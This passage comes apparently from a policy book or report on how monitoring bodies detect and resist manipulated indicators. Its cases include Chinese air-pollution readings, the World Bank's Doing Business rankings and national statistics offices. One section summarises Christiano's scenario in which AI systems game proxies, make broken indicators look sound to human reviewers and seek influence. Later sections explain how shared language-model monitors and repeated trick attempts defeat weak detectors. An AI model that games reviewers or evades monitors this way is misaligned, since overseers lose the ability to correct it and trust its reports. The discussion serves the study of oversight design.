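If a city subtracts the same amount from every reading, there is no break at the cut-off, so Ghanem and Zhang's test would miss the manipulation. Greenstone, He and colleagues could detect it in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022) because China later automated its monitors. The automated monitors sent readings to the central government in real time, so local officials had less opportunity to select or change them.

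Greenstone and colleagues compared reports from 654 stations in 123 cities just before and after each city switched to automated monitoring. Reported coarse-particle pollution jumped by 35 per cent and stayed higher. Satellite readings did not jump, and the equipment measuring coarse particles had not changed, so cities had most likely been under-reporting. In 33 of the 74 cities the researchers could test separately, the increase was too large to put down to chance. According to the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022), the average increase across cities was somewhat lower, at roughly 30 per cent.

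The studies differ on which cities manipulated their readings most. Ghanem and Zhang found stronger evidence in richer cities, while Greenstone and colleagues found more under-reporting in poorer ones. This may be because the studies covered different years, and because Ghanem and Zhang's statistic measures confidence that a break exists rather than its size. Some poorer cities may also have lowered all their readings instead of just those near the limit. An indicator that passes a test for bunching may therefore still be badly wrong.

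Automation did not end the manipulation. Yang (2026) reports in *Discussion of "Strategic Capture of Monitors"* that in 2018 officials and contractors in Linfen blocked the air inlets of monitoring stations and sprayed water on the sensors. This cut the readings by 30 to 50 per cent, and the police detained 16 people. Other cities made real improvements where pollution was measured. *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* found that pollution fell by 3.2 per cent near automated monitors relative to areas farther away.

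Such local clean-ups make satellite comparisons harder to interpret. If a city moves a polluting workshop from beside a monitor to a site seven kilometres away, the monitor correctly records cleaner air, but a satellite image that averages the air over ten kilometres may show no change. Yang points out that falsified readings would produce the same pattern. Higher-resolution images could distinguish relocation from falsification, as could signs of tampering such as sudden drops in the readings at night.

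### Planting errors and timing the repair

A seeded-error drill avoids some of this uncertainty because the testers know which cases contain planted errors. They record how many of these errors the staff find and correct, and how fast.

Suppose testers plant 40 errors in a welfare agency's files each year and give staff 30 days to correct them. The agency also publishes a correction rate, the share of recorded errors it fixes within 30 days.

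| | Year one | Year three |
|---|---|---|
| Errors planted | 40 | 40 |
| Noticed and recorded | 38 | 24 |
| Fixed within 30 days | 34 | 22 |
| Share of planted errors fixed | 85% | 55% |
| Correction rate the agency publishes for all its cases | 90% | 90% |

The published rate stays at 90 per cent because it leaves out errors that nobody notices. Staff still fix about nine in ten of the errors they record, but they now overlook 16 of the 40 planted ones instead of two. The fall of 30 percentage points is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the sample is small, and the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 49 points.

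Recording each stage separately shows where correction fails. This agency needs to help its reviewers notice errors. If staff had noticed 38 errors and fixed only 22, the agency would need to examine who has authority to approve fixes.

A drill can also help estimate how many real errors remain. Software engineers call this method error seeding. If reviewers find 24 of 40 planted errors, or 60 per cent, and also find 120 real ones, there were probably about 200 real errors, of which 80 remain. This assumes that planted and real errors are equally hard to find. If reviewers found only 40 per cent of the real errors, there were 300, and 180 remain. Planted errors are often easier to find than real ones, so these estimates are more likely to be too low than too high.

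Auditors and security agencies have run similar tests for years. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government for Congress, applied for subsidised health insurance by telephone and online in the names of 12 invented people. The federal insurance marketplace approved 11 of them, kept them covered for the rest of the year and re-enrolled them for 2015. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Neither test used a random sample, so the failure rates may not be typical. But both tests revealed weaknesses that a count of applications processed or passengers screened would not have shown.

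The insurance test is the closer precedent for testing corrective capacity, because it continued after the first mistake and gave the marketplace months to correct it. Most planted-fault tests check only whether people detect the fault. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment with programmers, for instance, nobody had to persuade a manager to withdraw a faulty system.

### Drills that people learn

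Staff who do better in a drill each year may be getting better at finding real errors, or they may only have learned what the testers' errors look like. A monitoring body can distinguish the two by applying Koretz and Béguin's idea to the drill. Suppose 20 of the planted errors resemble those from earlier years and 20 are new. If staff fix 18 of the familiar errors but only 9 of the new ones, the overall result of 27 out of 40 makes the office look better than it is. The new errors may be harder, so the testers should first try both sets on people who have never taken part in a drill. If those people do equally well on both, the gap in the staff's results probably comes from rehearsal.

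Unannounced visits prevent last-minute preparation, but they don't stop staff from learning which cases are planted. Keeping the stakes low helps more, because it gives staff less reason to find out.

### Faults too costly to plant

Testers should not plant errors that could do serious harm if nobody caught them, such as stopping a real family's benefit to see whether anyone restores it. In the third year of the example, staff had still not corrected 18 planted errors after 30 days, so the testers would need a complete list of the errors and the power to remove every one.

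Safer versions of the drill give up some realism:

- Testers can invent a claimant, as the Government Accountability Office did, so that no real person loses anything.
- They can plant the error in a copy of the system, although staff may work differently if they know it is a copy.
- They can let the office process a false decision but block it before any payment or letter goes out. This tests whether reviewers notice the error but not whether they would respond to a complaint.
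- They can follow serious errors that happened anyway, and record when someone first reported each one, when the office accepted it and when the people affected received a remedy.

Following real errors does no additional harm, but it misses errors that nobody reports. This method may be the only option for the largest decisions, because a country can't deliberately sign a disastrous national AI contract to see whether parliament cancels it. It can openly rehearse the technical steps of a withdrawal, as part of the reversibility assessments that Moon and Boudreaux recommend, and study how long past governments took to abandon failed systems. Neither the rehearsal nor the historical study shows whether ministers would be willing to act next time.

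### When to retire an indicator

A monitoring body needs a rule for deciding when these tests have discredited an indicator, and it should publish the rule before it sees the results. A reasonable version has three steps:

1. If a held-out measure or a drill worsens relative to the indicator by more than twice the typical error of the comparison, or if the data show clear traces of manipulation, the body suspends any rewards and penalties based on the indicator and opens an inquiry.
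2. Within a year, it repeats the test with fresh cases.
3. If the indicator fails again, the body stops using it for rewards or penalties, unless the inquiry has found a fault in the data collection that someone can repair.

The correction rate in the example would fail at the first step, because the drill result fell by three times its typical error while the published rate did not change. The body would then plant another 40 errors, including some of a new kind, before retiring the rate.

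Repeating the test makes the body less likely to discard good indicators. If it tests 20 sound indicators a year and each has a 5 per cent chance of failing by bad luck, about one will fail every year. The chance that a particular indicator fails two independent tests is 0.25 per cent, so the body would lose one of the 20 about once in 20 years. Requiring two failures also means the body will keep more bad indicators. A test that detects a real problem 80 per cent of the time will detect it twice running only 64 per cent of the time. Where the possible harm is severe, one failure may be enough to discard an indicator.

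Suspending penalties could also tempt an office with poor readings to fail the drill on purpose. The inquiry should therefore go ahead whatever the reading, and the office should still answer for what the investigators find.

The exception for repairable faults matters because retiring an indicator wastes years of readings. China kept measuring coarse particles after 2012 but changed how the figures reached the central government, because the problem was in the reporting. The correction rate would be harder to repair, because better record-keeping cannot record errors that nobody has noticed.

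Old readings may still be useful after an indicator is repaired. Greenstone and colleagues trained a neural network on the automated readings together with satellite and weather data, then used it to estimate what the earlier pollution reports should have been. A monitoring body could correct an agency's past scores in a similar way, but only if it had kept a held-out measure throughout, because one started after it became suspicious would provide no data from the earlier years.

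## Keeping the monitoring body itself correctable

A held-out measure or a seeded-error drill can expose a false indicator only if the people who run it are free to publish what they find. Someone who wants a better reading may find it easier to put pressure on those people than to fool them. This happened at the World Bank, where staff changed figures in two editions of *Doing Business*, a yearly ranking of countries by how easy it is to run a company there.

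### How the World Bank changed its rankings

In January 2021 the Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out what had happened. The firm's lawyers collected about five million documents, read 80,000 of them and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) reports their findings.

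China ranked 78th in the 2017 edition, and its officials complained repeatedly that the ranking did not reflect their reforms. In October 2017 the draft of the next edition put China 85th. Its score had risen, but countries with similar scores had improved more. At the time, the Bank's leaders were asking member governments, including China's, for more capital. Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked the ranking team to calculate China's position with Hong Kong's data added, which would have lifted it to 70th. The chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, ruled this out for political reasons. She asked the team to try using the better of the results for Beijing and Shanghai instead of their average, but that would have raised other countries as well.

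Georgieva's adviser Simeon Djankov, a founder of *Doing Business*, then worked with the team's managers, who looked for figures they could change with some justification and little effect on other countries. They found three, including the score for a Chinese law on secured loans, for which the team had at first withheld points. Experts disagreed about the law's effect, so a higher score was defensible, and no other country had the same law. The three changes added almost a point to China's score and returned it to 78th place. A senior manager told the investigators that Georgieva thanked him for doing his "bit for multilateralism".

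In the 2020 edition, the draft list of most improved countries ranked Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. Djankov, by then a director at the Bank, told the team to find a way to move Jordan out of first place. An employee he sent to Jordan reported that its data were correct, so the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on matters the ranking measured. Djankov also had the team leave out three of Azerbaijan's reforms because he distrusted its government.

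The officials dispute much of this. Kim said his aides might have misread a request for information, and the investigators found no proof that he ordered the changes. Djankov denied revising the 2018 edition, but the investigators did not find his denial credible. Georgieva disagreed with the findings, according to AP's *Inquiry puts ex-World Bank officials under scrutiny on China* (2021). She had moved to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) by then, where its board reviewed the allegations and kept her in her post.

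The changes to China's data would have been hard to spot from outside, because each was a judgement that an honest expert might have made. The evidence of tampering was that managers chose the result first and then looked for data to support it, which only emails and witnesses could show.

The witnesses raised their concerns with senior managers only after Djankov had left the Bank. He had told a team meeting that he had contacts in the Bank's ethics office and would find out if anyone complained about him. Some staff were on short contracts and feared they would have to leave the United States if they were not renewed. The World Bank dates the first internal reports to June 2020, more than two and a half years after the altered ranking of China came out. It made the problem public that August in its *Doing Business Data Irregularities Statement* (2020). It paused the next edition of *Doing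 Business* and ended the series in 2021.

Unwritten rules made it harder to object. Employees said the Bank never introduced a new method in the year it announced it, but nobody could show the investigators a written rule. Romer, who had been responsible for the 2017 edition, recalls in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* warning that the rankings were easy to manipulate.

### Two national statistical offices

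In early 2007 Argentina's government removed the official who ran the consumer price index. The economist Alberto Cavallo collected prices from a large supermarket's website between 2007 and 2011 and found inflation nearly three times the official rate. The same method gave results close to the official figures in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, so the fault probably lay in Argentina's index. A low figure saved the government money, because it had issued bonds whose payments rose with the index.

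In 2011 Argentina's government fined private consultancies that published their own inflation estimates. Opposition members of Congress, who had legal immunity, began publishing an average of those estimates instead. The IMF censured Argentina over its data in 2013, but the official price index improved only after voters elected a new government in 2015. The new government suspended the index and launched another in 2016, and the IMF then lifted its censure.

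On 1 August 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added just over 70,000 jobs in July, and cut its estimates for May and June by a total of 258,000. Within hours, President Donald Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and claimed that she had faked the figures. CBS News' *Trump nominates government economist to lead Bureau of Labor Statistics* reports that there is no evidence of this, and that the bureau often revises its figures as more survey responses arrive. AFP's *Trump names White House advisor Brett as replacement* (2026) notes that McEntarfer was one year into a four-year term.

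A career economist ran the bureau for the next year. Trump first nominated E. J. Antoni of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, but the White House withdrew the nomination after criticism of his qualifications. Trump then chose Brett Matsumoto, who had joined the bureau in 2015. Gurley and Ackerman report in *Trump taps career staffer to lead statistics agency whose chief he fired* that William Beach, who led the bureau during Trump's first term, said he was "relieved". The Senate confirmed Matsumoto by 51 votes to 47 on 7 August 2026 (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*).

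The American case is much milder than the Argentine one, because no evidence has emerged that the bureau altered a figure to please the White House. But revisions are corrections, and if statisticians can lose their jobs over a large revision, they have a reason to make smaller ones, and outsiders would struggle to notice. A monitoring body may likewise hesitate to admit that last year's reading was too favourable if its director has watched this happen.

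### Christiano's argument

In all these cases, people outside the office could still understand the figures well enough to work out what had gone wrong. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) argues that people may lose this ability as AI improves.

The argument starts from the claim that trial and error works better for goals that are easy to measure than for goals that are not. A campaign can learn how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and keeping the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it will widen the gap in how well people can achieve the two kinds of goals.

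People will respond by giving AI systems proxies for what they want. For example, a police force might aim to receive fewer complaints and make residents feel safer. Better policing would achieve both, but so would suppressing complaints and hiding the force's failures. For a while, people will notice when this happens and fix the proxy, perhaps by surveying victims of crime or banning the worst tricks.

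Eventually, the arrangement becomes too complex for anyone to work out which repair would help. People then have to find repairs by trial and error too, which again requires something to measure. Suppose an AI system is assigned to reduce the number of proxies that human reviewers report as broken. It could get the same score by fixing the proxies or by making the broken ones look sound. The failure in the control loop has then spread from the sensors to the process that repairs them.

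Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People would be getting richer for a while, and a country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals. All the systems pursuing simple goals would also oppose large attempts at reform.

The second half of the essay considers AI systems that seek influence for themselves. Defences against them, which Christiano calls "immune systems", work only while the defender understands more than the system it is trying to catch. If AI systems outthink people, the defences must use AI, which may also come to seek influence for itself.

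### Objections to the scenario

A critic responded at the end of 2019 that people try a new tool on everything, soon notice where it fails, and stop using it there. The critic's example was George Dantzig, who in the 1940s invented an efficient method for finding the best solution to problems with many constraints. When Dantzig used it to plan his diet, the computer recommended 500 gallons of vinegar. After he removed vinegar from the list of foods, it recommended 200 stock cubes a day. A few attempts later, he settled for a common-sense diet.

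But Dantzig could reject the diet before following it, whereas an AI system that acts on its own may do harm before anyone checks its actions. The diet was also absurd, which made the error easy to see. The World Bank's managers chose changes that would look reasonable, and an AI system rewarded for satisfying reviewers would tend to do the same.

The critic also saw no sign of the scenario in 2019, although AI was already in wide use. Defenders pointed to social media algorithms that maximise clicks, perhaps by making users' tastes more predictable. One defender replied that the scenario applies only once AI runs most of the economy. This is a fair reading of Christiano, but it means the absence of signs in 2019 or today is not strong evidence against the scenario. It also makes the scenario hard to test before it is too late to act on the result.

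The deepest disagreement is about whether measurement will remain a weakness of AI. The critic noted that machine learning also struggled with cause and effect and with small amounts of data, and that either could support an equally worrying story. The defender expected progress to remove those weaknesses and, with less confidence, thought AI would probably also learn to do what people mean instead of what they measure. If AI does learn this, people could ask it for an honest repair without giving it a number to pursue, and Christiano's argument would fail at that step.

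### When a regress of monitors is vicious

If a monitoring body needs a monitor, that monitor seems to need another, and so on without end. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) traces this regress to the Roman poet Juvenal. The regress is a problem if no monitor can do its job until the next one has done its own, but it is harmless if each new monitor only makes a working system a little better.

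Ordinary auditing is closer to the harmless kind of regress. In Gujarat, engineers rechecked 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. If a third group rechecked 20 per cent of the engineers' work, and so on for ever at the same price per check, the total cost would be 1.25 times that of the first audit (1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + …), and nobody would need more than a few levels.

Christiano's regress would be vicious because every level could fail for the same reason. That could happen only if people were unable to judge a repair by reasoning about it and had to rely on measured results, which the systems under repair could influence. Planted errors can interrupt this process only while people can invent realistic ones and recognise them afterwards. If an AI system makes mistakes that no tester could think of, it may pass every drill.

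Rahman's *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (2010) shows how planted errors can also keep a monitor honest. Ann owns a restaurant and pays Bob to check each night whether the money in the till matches the bills. If she pays him a flat wage, he has no reason to count. If she pays a bonus for finding a shortage, he can report one without counting. So Ann sometimes takes money from the till in secret. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a shortage, and on other nights only if he reports none.

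Suppose the wage is 100 a night and Bob would pay 10 to avoid counting. If Ann takes money one night in five, Bob nets 90 a night by counting honestly. He averages only 80 if he always reports that nothing is missing, because he loses his wage on the nights she takes money. If she takes money only one night in 20, he averages 95 without counting, so he stops. Ann can restore his motive by paying him more than 200, instead of the usual 100, whenever he finds a shortage that she caused.

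Rahman acknowledges that collusion can defeat the scheme if someone tells the monitor which cases are planted. The scheme also requires an employer who wants the truth. Ann does, because she loses money if Bob is careless, but a minister may prefer a monitoring body that finds nothing. The rule would also cost Bob his pay if he honestly reported a theft by somebody else. A monitoring body should therefore dock pay only for planted errors that its staff miss, and require evidence for every error they report.

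Hurwicz suggests other ways to stop the regress. Some officials are honest and have enough power to restrain the rest. Others act against corruption out of ambition. In one of his examples, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, until senior judicial officials organised a sting operation that also helped their own careers. Voters can be the final guardians if they can remove the people in charge. But they have to know that something is wrong, and they may depend on the monitoring body to tell them.

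### Monitors in a ring

Hurwicz also describes guards arranged in a circle instead of a hierarchy. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. Hurwicz says this works if watching a guard makes that guard truthful, which is a demanding condition.

Suppose three monitors form such a ring, and each has a 20 per cent chance of capture, meaning that it comes to serve the people it should be checking. Captured monitors always lie about their neighbour, and honest ones always tell the truth. Monitor 2 accuses monitor 1, monitor 1 accuses monitor 3, and monitor 3 vouches for monitor 2. Then either monitor 1 alone is captured, or monitors 2 and 3 both are. If captures are independent, the first case has a probability of 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 12.8 per cent and the second 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 3.2 per cent. An outsider should therefore be 80 per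 cent confident that monitor 1 is captured, which is enough to open an inquiry but not to dismiss anyone.

A ring of three monitors can raise the alarm, but someone outside it has to settle the dispute. The ring gives no warning if all three are captured and agree to vouch for one another.

### When one cause captures every monitor

With independent risks of 20 per cent, all three monitors are captured only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 per cent of the time. Now suppose half of each monitor's risk comes from a common cause, such as a new government that replaces the heads of all three. This event has a 10 per cent chance and captures everyone. If it does not happen, each monitor has a separate 11.1 per cent chance of capture, which keeps its total risk at 20 per cent. The chance that all three are captured is then

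0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³ ≈ 10.1 per cent

which is more than twelve times as high.

| Number of monitors | All captured, if the risks are independent | All captured, if half of each risk is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

If a single event can disable every monitor at once, going from three monitors to five barely reduces the chance that they all fail. Keeping three and cutting the chance of that event from 10 to 2 per cent, with each monitor's total risk of failure still at 20 per cent, would reduce the chance that all three fail to 2.6 per cent.

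Shared risk also makes the monitors' agreement weaker evidence that they have not been captured. If all three vouch for one another, the chance that all are captured is about 1.5 per cent when their risks are independent and 14 per cent when half of each risk is shared. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for monitors of AI oversight, but the pattern does not depend on the exact figures.

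Several things could act as a common cause:

- **Funders.** If one ministry pays for three monitors, a single budget decision can silence them all. Private money may not help if it comes from foundations and companies that have invested in the same AI developers.
- **Data.** Three teams that analyse the same agency's log of overrides will all be wrong if the agency has altered the log. At least one should collect its own evidence, for instance by interviewing claimants.
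- **AI models.** Monitors that use the same language model to read case files will share its blind spots. Buying from different companies may not be enough, because developers train on much of the same material, as the contamination of SWE-bench Verified showed.

A shared blind spot is easier to measure than a shared risk of capture. Testers could give all three monitors the same 40 planted errors. If each monitor misses eight and their mistakes are independent, the number of errors missed by all three should average less than one. If all three miss the same four, they probably share a weakness, although those four may just be harder to find.

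### Detectors that are slightly better than chance

Another reply to Christiano is that monitors do not have to outthink the systems they watch, because many weak checks can be combined into a strong one. If each check is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of 25 independent checks will be right about 85 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent.

This benefit also depends on the checks' errors being independent. If the errors have a correlation of just 0.1, the 101 checks together are about as accurate as nine independent ones, and the majority is right only 73 per cent of the time. Using one AI model for all the checks could easily produce a higher correlation.

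The argument also holds only if the system being checked cannot keep trying new tricks. If a detector catches 60 per cent of tricks, an office that can quietly test five different ones has a 92 per cent chance of finding one that gets through. Even if the detector catches 90 per cent, an office that tests 20 has an 88 per cent chance. An AI system in training may make far more attempts. A weak detector is therefore useful only if failed attempts are penalised, or if the people being checked cannot see which attempts failed.

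### What past exposures can prove

People eventually exposed the changes to *Doing Business*, Argentina's false inflation figures and the manipulation of Chinese air pollution data, so exposure is possible. These cases don't show how often manipulation is exposed, because manipulation that stays hidden can't be counted.

The exposures also depended on conditions that AI could weaken. In Argentina, supermarket prices provided an independent record, and at the World Bank enough people knew about the changes that some eventually spoke up. Suppose 12 employees know that a figure is false and each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. There is then a 46 per cent chance that at least one reports it. If AI systems do most of the work and only two employees know, that chance falls to 10 per cent.

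When an office has few potential witnesses, its manager can easily guess who complained. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) concludes that investigators should therefore not respond too predictably to complaints. If an inquiry always follows a complaint and never happens otherwise, a manager who faces one knows that somebody in the office complained. Suppose instead that 20 of 200 offices have a complainant, and the monitoring body investigates 12 of those and 36 of the others. The chance that somebody complained in any given investigated office is then only 25 per cent, although eight complaints have to wait.

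### Protecting the director without entrenching one

A fixed term offers little protection if a president can end it early, as McEntarfer's dismissal showed. The law should let a government remove the head of a monitoring body only for stated misconduct, and only if a court agrees. Staff need protection too. Machen and colleagues recommended that the World Bank reconsider its use of short contracts on the *Doing Business* team. A budget set for several years would prevent a government from underfunding a body whose director it cannot dismiss.

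Strong tenure also protects captured directors, as in Hungary, where long terms kept loyalists in office. Staggering the terms of a board's members partly solves this. If five members serve ten years each and one seat falls vacant every two years, a government needs about six years to appoint a majority. But a government that lasts 16 years, as Orbán's did, will fill every seat, and its successor will then have to wait six years for a majority. It is safer to let different institutions fill the seats, such as the courts, the opposition and a professional association of statisticians.

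The body will also make honest mistakes. Agencies should be able to challenge a reading before a panel that the director did not choose, and the body should publish the outcome. The panel should be able to order a correction but not to dismiss the director, so that nobody can use one mistaken reading as an excuse to remove an inconvenient director.

### Foreign and rival monitors

A monitor based abroad is harder for a government to dismiss and probably has different funders from domestic monitors. But the IMF took six years to censure Argentina and could not make it publish better figures. Foreign monitors may also depend on the governments they rate. The World Bank is owned by its member countries, and its leaders needed money from them just as the ranking was due. It also sold advice to countries that wanted to improve their rank. A foreign body that rates AI oversight should not take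 money from the governments or companies it rates, whether as contributions or consulting fees.

Rival monitors have a reason to expose one another's mistakes, as long as the agencies under review cannot choose their own monitor, as Gujarat's plants could. Argentina's consultancies were effective rivals because they collected their own prices, and members of Congress kept the estimates public after the consultancies were fined. A country could protect this kind of publication in advance by giving universities and the opposition a legal right to publish competing readings.

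### Open data and gaps in the record

Machen and colleagues also recommended an independent audit of the *Doing Business* data and suggested giving outside researchers access to the data. Researchers would probably have needed the earlier draft to detect the changes for China, since each could pass as an expert's judgement in the final data. A monitoring body should therefore keep every version of its data and record who made each change, when and why. With such a record, readers could have seen three changes in China's favour within two weeks of publication.

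Another recommendation was to keep rankings within the team until they were final. Kim's office received the draft on 11 October 2017, and the Bank published the report on 31 October, which left nearly three weeks for pressure on the rankings. A monitoring body could deposit its draft with an outside archive before any minister or senior manager sees it. This would make later changes visible without preventing them. Personal details would have to stay out of the public version.

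Missing data should raise an alarm, because an office that expects a bad reading may prefer to send none. The body can publish a calendar of releases and treat a missing reading as a poor one until someone explains it. Many gaps will have innocent causes, such as the government shutdown that left the United States without an official unemployment rate for October 2025, so the first response should be a phone call and a request for the raw records.

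The rule should also cover records that would help an investigation. WilmerHale's lawyers could not recover data from employees' phones because the Bank wiped them when people left or upgraded. A monitoring body should keep such records longer than any director's term.

The largest gaps occur when a whole series ends. The World Bank published the final edition of *Doing Business* in October 2019 and its successor, *Business Ready*, in October 2024, so for five years it published no ranking that would have shown a country's business rules getting worse.
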